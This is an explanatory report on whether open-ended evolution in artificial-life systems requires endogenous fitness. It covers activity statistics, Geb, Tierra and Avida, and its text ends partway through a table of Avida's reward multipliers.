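# Whether open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness

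## What open-ended evolution and endogenous fitness mean

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour with no known end point. Life on Earth is the usual example, because new species and new ways of living still appear after about four billion years. Computer programs that imitate evolution mostly improve for a while and then stop producing anything fundamentally new, however long they run. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies life by building lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry, have tried for decades to make systems that keep producing novelty as life on Earth does.

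Many of them blame the way the programs choose parents. In most programs, a designer writes a score and the software breeds from the high scorers. In nature there is no such score, and whether an organism leaves offspring depends on what it does in its world. Reproductive success of that kind is endogenous fitness (also called implicit or intrinsic fitness). Designer-set fitness is a score or rule, fixed from outside, that decides which individuals reproduce. The dispute is over whether open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness.

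Evolution by natural selection has three ingredients: individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. This is roughly the geneticist Richard Lewontin's formulation. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) treats it as one case of a wider process, because long-lived clonal organisms and whole branches of the tree of life adapt without populations or reproduction. This report uses Lewontin's version because the worlds discussed here all contain reproducing populations.

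An evolutionary algorithm applies the recipe to engineering. Someone who wants a good antenna starts with a few hundred random designs, each a string of numbers. A fitness function, a piece of code that takes in a design and returns a score, rates them all. The program copies the best designs with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats. According to *Genesis* (2026), virtually every evolutionary algorithm relies on such a function, and biological evolution has none. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* explains what the function replaces. An organism has a genotype (its inherited description) and a phenotype (the body and behaviour that grow from it), and the phenotype has to survive and reproduce in an environment. The algorithm skips this growth and interaction with the environment, and the fitness function directly supplies the resulting numbers of births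 and deaths.

In a typical artificial-life world, described in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995), agents wander a two-dimensional plane looking for a resource that the program replenishes from time to time. Whether an agent survives and reproduces depends on how much it finds and on its own metabolism. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024), researchers build into such worlds some feature of nature that they suspect matters, then run them to see how long new things keep appearing and why they stop.

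### Novelty, adaptation and complexity

The loosest definition of open-ended evolution requires only novelty. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a workshop in York (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016), describes a system that can produce a continual stream of novel organisms and does not settle into some quasi-stable state. But a random-number generator can also produce new strings indefinitely, so most researchers require the novelties to be adaptive, meaning that they help the organisms that have them to survive or reproduce. Mark Bedau's 1998 definition, which Soros and colleagues present alongside several competing definitions, requires new kinds of adaptive response to new kinds of adaptive challenge.

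Stronger definitions also include complexity. In 2008, Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues required complexity to be able to increase indefinitely. Alastair Channon objected that if growing complexity is part of the definition, researchers can't ask whether open-ended evolution causes it. Wolfgang Banzhaf objected that a finite universe cannot support endless levels of complexity, so unbounded novelty should be enough. In machine learning, Hughes and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition but acknowledges that whether a system counts as open-ended then depends on the observer.

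Researchers are unlikely to agree on a definition of open-ended evolution soon, and *TerraLingua* (2026) gives a good reason. Most definitions require the researcher to specify in advance which entities and dimensions to watch, but an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions nobody foresaw.

Some researchers have responded by sorting open-endedness into kinds. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, list four things that a system might go on generating:

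- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions
- improvements in the capacity to evolve, which they call the evolution of evolvability
- major transitions, in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit
- semantic evolution, in which meanings shift, as happens with the tags that people attach to photographs on a website.

They admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but they need a word like it because Hintze built a very simple system that keeps generating new entities, all of them statistically much alike.

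Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, sorts novelties by how much an observer must revise the description of the system to include them. In a world of virtual creatures that slither, a limb of unusual length is an exploratory novelty, because the observer only has to change a number in the existing description. Legged walking is expansive, because the description needs a new entry but already includes the concept of "moving forward on land". Flight is transformational, because it needs a concept that the description lacked. Taylor adapted the scheme from Banzhaf and colleagues, who do not count exploratory novelty as open-ended. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains that they regard such variation as normal in any dynamical system. Taylor counts it because a fixed space of possibilities can be so large that evolution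 could not visit every adaptive point within the lifetime of the universe. In that practical sense, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended".

### From Packard to Taylor

Nils Barricelli described a world without a fitness function in 1957, and Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee described another in 1970. The current distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation comes from a 1988 paper by Norman Packard. Packard wrote that a specified fitness function governs evolution in extrinsic adaptation, while intrinsic adaptation happens "automatically" through the dynamics of many interacting subsystems that are all evolving.

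Channon and Damper (1998), in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, renamed the pair artificial and natural selection. They argued that artificial selection can select only for what its designer specified, so anything unspecified that emerges during a run must be the result of natural selection within the system. As a practical objection to artificial selection, they cited Zaera, Cliff and Bruten, who failed to evolve schooling in simulated fish and concluded that writing a fitness function that captures schooling can be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand.

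Channon and Damper attribute surprises to natural selection, but they expressly allow that surprises can occur in a system that also uses a fitness function. They deny only that the function is necessary or sufficient for surprises. The trouble with the fish shows that some goals are hard to score, but it doesn't show that scoring blocks novelty.

Taylor (2001), in *Creativity in Evolution*, arranged existing systems by how far they had moved from a designer's goal. Under an ordinary fitness function, the population climbs to a predefined peak and generally stays there. Coevolution makes the target less fixed. Hillis (1990) evolved sorting algorithms against lists of numbers, rewarding the algorithms for sorting the lists and the lists for making the algorithms fail, so each population kept making the other's task harder. But Hillis had still specified the task, and neither population could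 invent another. The systems furthest from a designer's goal are those in which individuals compete for a limited resource such as memory or processor time. An individual's fitness then depends on who else is alive, each adaptation changes the conditions for everybody else, and the population keeps changing. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after Van Valen's 1973 paper.

Even so, Taylor was unimpressed by what such worlds had produced. Most of their innovations were variations on what already existed, such as tighter code. In his view, a system could be open-ended without being creative. Creative innovations would include sensing a new aspect of the world or learning to fly.

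### Three questions in one word

Packard's definition of intrinsic adaptation already combines two properties, the absence of a designer's score and the presence of interacting organisms. Later usage often adds a third, that the organisms copy themselves. The formalism in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* helps to separate them. Taylor divides any evolutionary system into three processes: generation, which turns a genotype into a phenotype; evaluation, which settles who reproduces; and reproduction with variation, which makes the new genotype. Each can be extrinsic, meaning that special-purpose code acts on the organisms from outside, or intrinsic, meaning that the organisms and the general laws of their world carry it out. Evaluation has the form

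$$E_L(p, c_a, c_b)$$

where *p* is the phenotype, *L* stands for the fixed laws of the world, $c_a$ is the nonliving surroundings and $c_b$ is the other organisms nearby. The output is the individual's lifespan, its schedule of reproduction and its mates.

Three questions follow. The first is who makes the copies. If organisms build or copy their own offspring, the system has agent-driven reproduction. The second is what determines which individuals reproduce. It may be a score defined by the designer, or it may be what the organisms do and what happens to them. The third is whether this standard changes with the population. It does if the other organisms, $c_b$, affect the result. When organisms affect one another's chances of surviving and reproducing, this is called ecological interaction.

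An invented world shows that the answers can vary independently. Its inhabitants, called grazers, live on a grid where sugar grows, and each has a genome that sets how it moves. At first, the designer's software runs everything. It puts each grazer alone on a fresh grid for a thousand steps, counts the sugar it eats, copies the top tenth with a few random changes and deletes the rest. A given way of moving earns the same count in every generation.

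In another version, the grazers copy themselves and nothing else changes. Each genome contains a copying routine, and the software lets a grazer run it if the grazer's sugar count is in the top tenth. Mutations can now change how accurately a lineage copies itself, which they could not do before. Some selection also happens outside the designer's criterion, because a grazer with a broken routine leaves no offspring whatever its score. But the sugar count still determines which grazers can reproduce, and the grazers still feed alone.

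Restore the original copying and change only who decides. The software stops counting. Each grazer lives on a walled plot of its own, where every step costs sugar. A grazer with no sugar dies, and one with enough can spend it on a child, which the software copies onto a new plot. When plots run out, the software clears one at random. Nobody ranks the grazers, and the ones that gather well and spend on children leave more descendants. This is endogenous fitness, yet the standard stands still, because no grazer ever meets another. A genome that outbreeds a rival today would outbreed it at any time. (The designer did set the price of a child, and one could call that a rule about who reproduces. The line is blurred in real worlds too: Channon and Damper describe the conservation of energy in PolyWorld, a simulated ecology, as an implicit fitness function.)

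Another variant of the original setup changes only the standard. The software still counts sugar and copies the top tenth, but the whole population now feeds on one grid. Rushing to the richest patch works when few grazers do it and fails when they all do. The standard therefore changes with the grazers' behavior, although the designer's count still decides which of them are copied and the software still does the copying. Hillis's sorting contest was of this type.

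Existing worlds also mix intrinsic processes with ones handled by the software. In Geb, Channon's world of fighting and mating creatures, selection is intrinsic, but Taylor classifies both reproduction and the growth of each creature's neural network as handled by the software.

The distinction matters because the theoretical case for endogenous fitness is mainly a case for a moving standard. Taylor reasons that individuals which do not interact, under fixed rules of evaluation and reproduction, will climb to a local peak and stop. If the organisms control their own copying, evolution may find better kinds of mutation and get off that peak, but the population will still stop once everyone reaches the best that a fixed standard allows. By this reasoning, only a moving standard keeps driving evolution, so the walled plots should stall despite their endogenous fitness, while the shared grid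 might keep going for longer without it.

A separate argument for making the processes intrinsic is that a process the organisms carry out themselves can change in ways nobody provided for. A designer can write code that alters the scoring or the copying, but only in the ways the code specifies.

At the York workshop, Nathaniel Virgo disputed the need for a changing fitness standard. Virgo hypothesized that open-endedness is a property of the fitness landscape, the map from possible organisms to their fitness. A landscape with enough dimensions, on which fitter forms tend to be more complex and small steps connect them, might keep evolution going without coevolution or a changing environment. According to Taylor, generation, evaluation and reproduction account only for exploratory open-endedness, while the expansive and transformational kinds depend on what organisms are made of and how rich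 the laws of their world are. If Taylor is right, endogenous fitness cannot produce these more interesting kinds by itself, whether or not it is necessary.

### How to test a claim of necessity

A feature is necessary for open-ended evolution if no system can be open-ended without it, so a single open-ended system that lacks the feature refutes the claim that it is necessary. The direct test is to remove the feature from an open-ended system and see whether novelty stops appearing. If it does, the claim gains support, provided that the removal did not break something else and that the run was long enough. A system that has the feature and stalls anyway shows only that the feature is not sufficient. For example, the numbers in Barricelli's early model reproduced and mutated, but Barricelli remarked, in a passage that Taylor quotes, that they would never become anything more complex than "plain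 numbers". This does not show whether open-ended evolution requires self-reproduction.

Taylor and colleagues expect each kind of open-ended evolution to have its own set of individually necessary and jointly sufficient mechanisms, so a mechanism that one kind needs may be irrelevant to another. They also insist on separating the observable hallmarks of open-endedness from the mechanisms that might explain them. Without that separation, the claim that open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness could become true by definition.

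Whether open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness can depend entirely on which hallmark is used to define it. Channon pointed out that if selection favours longer strings of bits, and strings can grow, new adaptive traits will keep evolving. This is a fixed rule that a designer could impose in one line of code. So if open-ended evolution means only the ongoing appearance of new adaptive traits, it does not require endogenous fitness. Channon used the example to argue for a more demanding definition.

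Proposed lists of requirements for open-ended evolution do not settle whether it needs endogenous fitness. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, names five: individuals that reproduce robustly, a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions, the capacity to produce more complex offspring, mutational pathways to other viable individuals, and a drive for continued evolution. The list does not include the absence of a designer's score, though endogenous fitness could be one source of the drive. Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four more specific conditions and built an artificial world to test them.

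The larger difficulty is a shortage of positive cases. The biosphere is the main one that researchers agree on, but Guillaume Beslon has conjectured that even its major transitions must run out, because larger units live in smaller populations, where beneficial mutations are less likely to spread. Packard and colleagues judged in 2019 that artificial-life models could not yet match the open-endedness of biology. Geb and one other artificial ecosystem have passed a statistical test based on how long adaptive components persist, but *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) still reports relatively few examples.

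The biosphere is the one agreed case of open-ended evolution, and a single case cannot show which of its features matter. Its organisms copy themselves, no designer scores them, and they affect one another's chances of surviving and reproducing. They also have a very rich chemistry, enormous populations and billions of years in which to evolve. Nobody can rerun the biosphere with one of these features removed to see whether evolution would still be open-ended.

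Human culture seems to be a second case, according to Channon and colleagues. Bedau has used patent records to make a similar suggestion about technology. But inventions need people to copy them, often with a purpose in mind. If technology counts as open-ended evolution, then open-ended evolution does not require agent-driven reproduction.

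## How continuing novelty is measured

Researchers have to judge from a finite run whether an evolving system will keep producing novelty. A popular way to do this is with evolutionary activity statistics, which Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed in the 1990s. These statistics are based on the idea that useful innovations tend to last. If a new gene helps its carriers, their descendants will probably still have it much later, while a harmful gene soon disappears.

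### Counting what lasts

A researcher first decides what to track. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, call the tracked items components. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component *i* has a counter that goes up by one at every time step at which the component exists:

$$\Delta_i(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if component } i \text{ exists at time } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

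Adding up these increments gives the component's cumulative activity:

$$a_i(t)=\begin{cases}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\Delta_i(\tau) & \text{if component } i \text{ exists at time } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is simply the component's age, leaving out any periods of absence. Four statistics for the whole system follow from it:

- Diversity, $D(t)$, is the number of components present.
- Total activity, $A_{cum}(t)=\sum_i a_i(t)$, is the sum of their ages.
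- Mean activity is total activity divided by diversity.
- New activity, $A_{new}(t)$, is the summed activity of components that have only just lasted long enough to count as adaptive, divided by diversity.

Total activity measures how much adaptive success has built up, and new activity measures whether innovations are still arriving. Both matter because a population could keep its old genes indefinitely without producing new ones, or produce new genes and lose them just as fast.

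A gene can also last through luck, so Bedau and colleagues estimate the effect of luck by running a neutral "shadow" with the same mutation rate alongside the real system. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. Nothing in the shadow survives because it is useful, so activity in the real run counts as adaptive only where it exceeds activity in the shadow.

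The statistics then sort systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so it also grows without bound if mean activity does. Later versions of the scheme put such systems in class 3 as well. A quantity counts as unbounded here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as the run continues. Logarithmic growth fails this condition, even though it has no ceiling.

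Bedau and colleagues compared the fossil record with Echo, an artificial world by John Holland. Echo's agents fight, trade and mate, and they copy themselves once they have gathered enough resources, so their fitness is endogenous. The researchers varied the mutation rate, the chance of interaction and a metabolic tax. With almost no mutation, or with mutation at nearly every position, Echo behaved like its shadow and fell into class 1. The highest class it reached was class 2, in which adaptations keep arising but diversity is bounded. The fossil record fell into class 3 in two databases, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Echo had endogenous fitness and ecological interaction but did not reach class 3, which suggests that these two features are not sufficient to produce it.

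Bedau and colleagues tested the biosphere less strictly than artificial systems, however. They did not compare the fossil record with a neutral shadow, a control model without selection, because they reasoned that badly adapted families would mostly die out before leaving fossils. They also acknowledged that more fossils survive from recent periods than from older ones, which could make diversity appear to grow faster than it did.

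### Correcting for luck gene by gene

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that Geb was the first artificial world to reach class 3, then looked for weaknesses in the test. The main weakness is that after millions of steps of random selection, the shadow population no longer resembles the real one, so it no longer shows how chance alone would change the real one.

Channon published a repair in 2003 and described it in detail in 2006, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. The program records which components exist at regular snapshots, and after each snapshot it resets the shadow to match the real population. It then compares the two runs component by component:

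$$\Delta_i^N(t)=\Delta_i^R(t)-\Delta_i^S(t)$$

Here *R* marks the real run, *S* the shadow and *N* the normalised result. A component gains a point when it survives only in the real run, loses one when it survives only in the shadow, and gains nothing when it survives in both. The sum of these points is its normalised activity, $a_i^N(t)$, which is again zero while the component is absent from the real run.

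Channon also changed how the test measures typical success. If diversity is bounded, a single gene that never dies out can raise mean activity forever, so the revised test also requires median activity to grow without bound.

New activity needed a new threshold as well. Luck should push a useless component's score below zero as often as above it. Channon therefore takes the most negative score in the run, drops the minus sign, and treats any component above that level as adaptive. Each component counts as new only once, when it first passes the threshold:

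$$A_{new}^N(t)=\frac{1}{D^R(t)}\sum_{i\ \text{new at}\ t}a_i^N(t)$$

An invented example with three genes and four snapshots shows the arithmetic. In the table, 1 means present and 0 means absent.

| Gene | Real run, steps 1–4 | Shadow, steps 1–4 | Basic activity at step 4 | Normalised activity at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
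| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the basic count, total activity at the four steps is 3, 6, 6 and 8, and A and B look equally successful. But random selection in the shadow lost A at steps 2 and 4 while the real population kept it, so A gains two points. B survived in the shadow every time, so its survival is not evidence that it helps. C loses a point at step 3, but it is already extinct in the real run, so its activity is zero. The normalised total is therefore 0, 1, 1 and 2.

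No gene present in the real run has a negative score, so the threshold here is zero. Gene A passes it at step 2, when three genes are present, so new activity is 1/3. New activity is zero at steps 3 and 4. The normalised total is still rising at step 4, but only because one old gene keeps surviving. If the run went on like this, it would not count as unbounded evolution, because nothing new would be arriving.

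### Geb

Geb is a 20-by-20 grid whose edges wrap around. Each square holds at most one agent, and there is no food. Each agent's genome is a string of bits that encodes rules for growing a small neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can try to mate with the agent in front, kill it, turn left, turn right or move forward. A child goes into the square beyond the mate, or replaces the mate if that square is full. Whether an agent leaves descendants depends entirely on what it and its neighbours do.

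Each of Channon's runs began with agents whose genome was a single bit. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time, and its members kept one another moving with their signals. "Rebels" then evolved that could turn to face a circling agent and hold their direction while attacking and mating. After that, Channon could see that the agents were changing but could not work out what most of them were doing.

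For the statistics, Channon counted parts of the growth rules as components, but only when an agent's development could use them. The revised test covered 20 runs, with a snapshot every thousand steps. In a typical run of about eight million steps, normalised total and median activity kept rising, new activity stayed positive and diversity stayed bounded. This puts the run in class 3, through growing success per component. Five runs departed from this pattern because three populations effectively died out and two stagnated when their only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population of at most 400 agents, which can hold only one or two species at a time.

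Channon concluded that there was reason to believe Geb's evolution was unbounded. As Taylor and colleagues point out, no finite run can prove that evolution is unbounded, and researchers can only report growth up to a certain time. Geb's fitness is endogenous, but on Taylor's classification the software does the copying. If Geb does keep producing new adaptations, this kind of open-ended evolution does not require agent-driven reproduction.

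In 2024 Channon reported, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, that the complexity of Geb's most complex agent rises only with the logarithm of the limits on population and network size. Extending that trend to a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents gives about 53 active "genes" per agent, compared with roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in a nematode worm.

### What critics dispute

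Carlo Maley built a series of toy models to find out how little a model needs to show unbounded activity. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) reported that the models eventually showed it. Because the models were so unimpressive, Maley concluded that open-ended evolution must involve something more. Channon rejects the result because one model produced less new activity than its shadow, another had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley examined both only during their early growth.

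Miconi's doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), which Channon supervised, argues that activity statistics have limits for detecting Darwinian evolution and proposes a different statistic, Fitness Transmission. This statistic uses only family records. It measures an individual's fitness by its number of grandchildren and looks for signs that fitness runs in families. If Miconi is right, a system that passes the activity test also needs a separate check that inherited differences affect reproduction.

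Passing the test also does not show whether organisms are becoming more complex. Miconi, in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that selection favours whatever brings an immediate advantage, and that simple competitors often beat complex ones by exploiting a weak point. Adaptive success could therefore accumulate without complexity increasing, which is why Channon measures the growth of complexity separately.

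Taylor and colleagues report David Ackley's objection that a researcher who has decided in advance to count components such as genes or cells will not directly see a new kind of unit form. Ackley considers such major transitions the most important part of open-ended evolution. Bedau and colleagues had already called this limitation the "emergence problem" and argued that big innovations should still show up indirectly. For instance, someone counting cell types would see a burst of activity when multicellular life appeared.

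Stout and Spector (2005) tried to break the revised test, and their failure to do so is its best defence. They applied it to systems that no one would call lifelike, including populations evolving by pure chance, under fixed fitness functions, and under fitness functions that changed at regular intervals. None of them reached class 3. They found that with a simple fitness function, more innovation seems to mean less persistence. To pass the test, a function would have to keep requiring new adaptations while keeping the old ones useful, and they doubted that any simple function could do both.

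These experiments come close to a direct comparison between endogenous and designer-set fitness, and they count in favour of endogenous fitness. But they tested only simple fitness functions, and a designer might still write a more elaborate one that passes.

### The Tree of Life Simulation

Channon has since arranged the tests into a procedure of five steps:

1. Compute basic total activity, and stop if it is bounded.
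2. Run a shadow and compute the normalised statistics.
3. Check that new activity stays positive while total and median activity grow without bound.
4. Raise physical limits such as memory or population size, and check that the ceiling on complexity keeps rising with them.
5. Measure how fast complexity grows as the limits rise.

The first step is easy to apply because it needs no shadow, but Channon could name only two artificial worlds that had passed it, Geb and a computational ecosystem by Pichler. Only Geb had also passed the third step.

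*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, March 2026) applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation, which Sinapayen wrote. The program keeps creating agents with random traits in the middle of a 50 by 50 grid. Most die without reproducing, but after a few hundred time steps a lineage usually survives. Agents live by eating one another. An agent can attack only agents that its sensors detect in its own cell, and it succeeds only if it has more energy than its prey. An agent with enough energy clones itself, and about half of the clones are subject to mutation. Fitness is endogenous, and the agents clearly affect one another's chances of surviving and reproducing.

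De Pinho and Sinapayen ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each. Basic total activity looked unbounded in eight runs and bounded in four, and was unclear in the other eight. No run passed the third step. New activity was almost always zero, and normalised total and median activity stayed bounded or fell. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection in the shadow run preserved more variety than natural selection did in the real run.

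They sorted the curves by eye, which partly explains why they classed so many as unclear. Taylor and colleagues had recommended fitting functions to the data and testing whether a bounded or an unbounded one fits better. Researchers on a long-running experiment with *E. coli* did this and found that a power law with no upper limit best describes the bacteria's rising fitness.

The definition of a component probably matters more. De Pinho and Sinapayen defined a gene as one value of one trait, such as a speed of 3. A change in speed from 3 to 4 can therefore count as a new gene, while a new way of life that combines old values in a new way adds no component. Their list of genes also leaves out the sensors, which are heritable and determine what an agent can eat. They acknowledge that the simulation might pass if the components were individuals or species instead. The result is some evidence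 that endogenous fitness and ecological interaction are not enough for open-ended evolution, but the zero out of 20 makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

### How a measure can prejudge the answer

Subtracting the shadow removes everything that random selection would also have produced. A system without selection therefore scores about zero, however much novelty it generates, so equating open-ended evolution with class 3 makes selection necessary by definition.

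The test does not make endogenous fitness necessary in the same way. The shadow replaces whatever selection the real system has, which Channon explicitly says can be artificial. But the test's emphasis on persistence can disadvantage a system whose designer sets the selection rule. Novelty search, for example, selects whatever differs most from what came before. No behaviour keeps its advantage for long, so the system might produce new behaviours indefinitely while accumulating little activity.

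Researchers who want to credit such systems can measure novelty more directly. Soros and Stanley, for instance, tracked the variance in behaviour in their artificial world Chromaria. The MODES toolbox, by Dolson and colleagues, separately measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity. It replaces the shadow with a filter that keeps only components whose descendants persist for many generations, so researchers do not have to build a new shadow for every system. Channon objects that persistence alone does not show that a component is useful.

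The main reason not to require adaptation, given by Packard and colleagues, is that novelty can keep appearing in artificial systems with no evident adaptive pressure. A test that requires adaptation would exclude these systems whatever they produce. However, a measure of novelty alone can also credit trivial variety, as in Hintze's system.

Observer-based definitions are meant to exclude trivial variety without requiring adaptation. Hughes and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if they become increasingly hard to predict for an observer whose knowledge stops at a fixed point in time. They are learnable if seeing more of the system's history makes them easier to predict. Television static is not learnable, because watching it for hours does not help anyone predict the next frame. Neither condition depends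 on reproduction, selection or the source of the products, so a system whose designer scores every candidate can qualify.

An observer can also be a program, as in a study of patents that Packard and colleagues describe. A learning algorithm processed the patent records as they accumulated, and a new cluster of technology counted as interesting if it was statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. The researchers did not have to list the clusters in advance, which eases the emergence problem. However, a different algorithm might have detected different clusters. Activity statistics avoid this dependence on an observer once the components are fixed.

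Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024) doubt that any fixed measure can be adequate, because a truly open-ended system will eventually move outside it. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) accepts their argument and focuses on the mechanisms that produce novelty instead of measuring open-endedness. That is reasonable when building a system, but testing whether endogenous fitness is necessary requires some way to recognise a counterexample. Under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, a designer-scored system would be a counterexample if it stayed novel and learnable. Channon's procedure would also require it to keep accumulating components that last longer than chance can explain.

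## Organisms that copy themselves

The ecologist Thomas Ray thought that no system could stay open-ended if its designer scored the organisms. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) traces the problem to copying. In most simulations of evolution, an organism is a list of data that cannot reproduce itself. The simulator copies it, so a programmer has to write a rule in advance for choosing what to copy. Ray argued that selection by such a rule "can never be as creative as natural selection". Organisms that copy themselves don't need a programmer to write this rule.

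This argument rests on a general claim that whatever does the copying in a computer model of evolution determines fitness. When the simulator copies the organisms, one fitness function applies to the whole population, but when organisms copy themselves, each one's success depends on its own surroundings, including the other organisms. Ray's example is marine algae before herbivores existed. Their success depends largely on how efficiently they turn sunlight into new cells. Once a mutant can engulf other algae, success also depends on catching prey and avoiding being eaten. Ray expected self-copying programs to evolve ways of exploiting one another that no programmer would have thought of, and each of these would change what it takes to succeed.

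### Tierra

Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer inhabited by short programs, to put this into practice. He simulated the computer partly for safety, because self-copying programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to remove. The programs compete for memory, which Ray compared to living space, and for processor time, which he compared to energy.

The memory, or "soup", has room for 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own block, which other programs can read and run but cannot overwrite. Programs refer to places in memory by pattern instead of by number. To find its copying routine, for example, a program gives a short pattern of do-nothing instructions, and the system looks for the nearest match, which can be inside another program.

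Each run starts with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which Ray wrote by hand. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves an empty block of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and executes an instruction that starts the child on its own processor. This takes 839 steps the first time and 813 after that.

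Tierra gives every program a turn on the processor, and Ray could set how a turn's length depended on the program's length. Equal turns favour short programs, which have less to copy. Turns proportional to program length favour neither short nor long programs, and turns that grow faster than program length favour long ones.

Mutations come from random bit flips, which happen at a low rate throughout the soup and more often during copying, at about one flip for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also misfire occasionally, so an instruction that should add 1 might add 2. Once the soup is 80% full, with about 375 programs of the ancestor's length, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward.

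### Parasites, then stasis

Ray designed the ancestor only to copy itself. Within the first few million instructions of a run, programs typically appeared that could not copy themselves on their own. One of them arises from a single flipped bit in the ancestor, which turns the pattern marking the copying routine into the pattern marking the program's end. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only the first 45. Its child is a parasite, which has no copying routine but can reproduce by running a neighbour's if the system finds one when the child calls for it.

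Other kinds of program followed:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant program | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | Survives alongside the resistant program |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
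| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when it lies next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures their processors |

When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and loads it with the hyperparasite's location and length. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives, in which the social programs and then the cheaters evolved.

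These results support part of Ray's argument, because nobody had programmed any of these relationships. Ray also found that parasites helped keep a community diverse. With mutation turned off, a community of host programs of 20 different lengths had only eight lengths left after 30 million instructions. When Ray repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

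But Tierra did not keep producing new relationships. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reports that every run eventually produced only selectively neutral new variants, which reproduced no better or worse than the old ones. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray described runs that differed only in their random numbers and in which selection favoured short programs. In each run, the programs shrank to a minimum length and stayed there. The minimum was 22 instructions in one run, and 27 and 30 in others. The 22-instruction program could copy itself in 146 steps, but a population stuck at 30 apparently had no easy path to it.

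In one longer run, the population after 15 billion instructions contained a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use. With length-neutral turns, programs stayed near the ancestor's length for up to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then grew to lengths of 400 to 800 within another one or two million. After that, Ray saw long quiet periods and chaotic ones, but programs did not get substantially longer.

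In one run, program length apparently grew without limit and passed 23,000 instructions, but Ray's rule for sharing out processor time directly rewarded length in that run. Channon gives a similar example, in which strings keep growing because selection favours longer ones.

Tierra's programs copy themselves, nobody scores them, and they strongly affect one another's survival. Evolution in Tierra still reached stasis, so these features are not enough for open-ended evolution.

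### Avida

Ray also proposed an experiment that would separate self-copying from endogenous fitness. A programmer would insert useful software into a Tierran program and give that program processor time according to how well the software worked. The programs would still copy themselves, but Ray called this artificial selection.

Avida, which Ofria, Brown and Adami developed in 1993 after Tierra's example, works similarly. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported its best-known experiment in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, which tested whether complex abilities can evolve by building on simpler ones. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions that could only copy itself. Every program received processor time in proportion to its length, and could receive it faster by reading in numbers and performing any of nine logical operations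 on them.

The only logic instruction in Avida's language is NAND, which returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. Programs have to build every other operation from it. Lenski and colleagues doubled the reward for each additional NAND that an operation needs:

| Operations | NANDs needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
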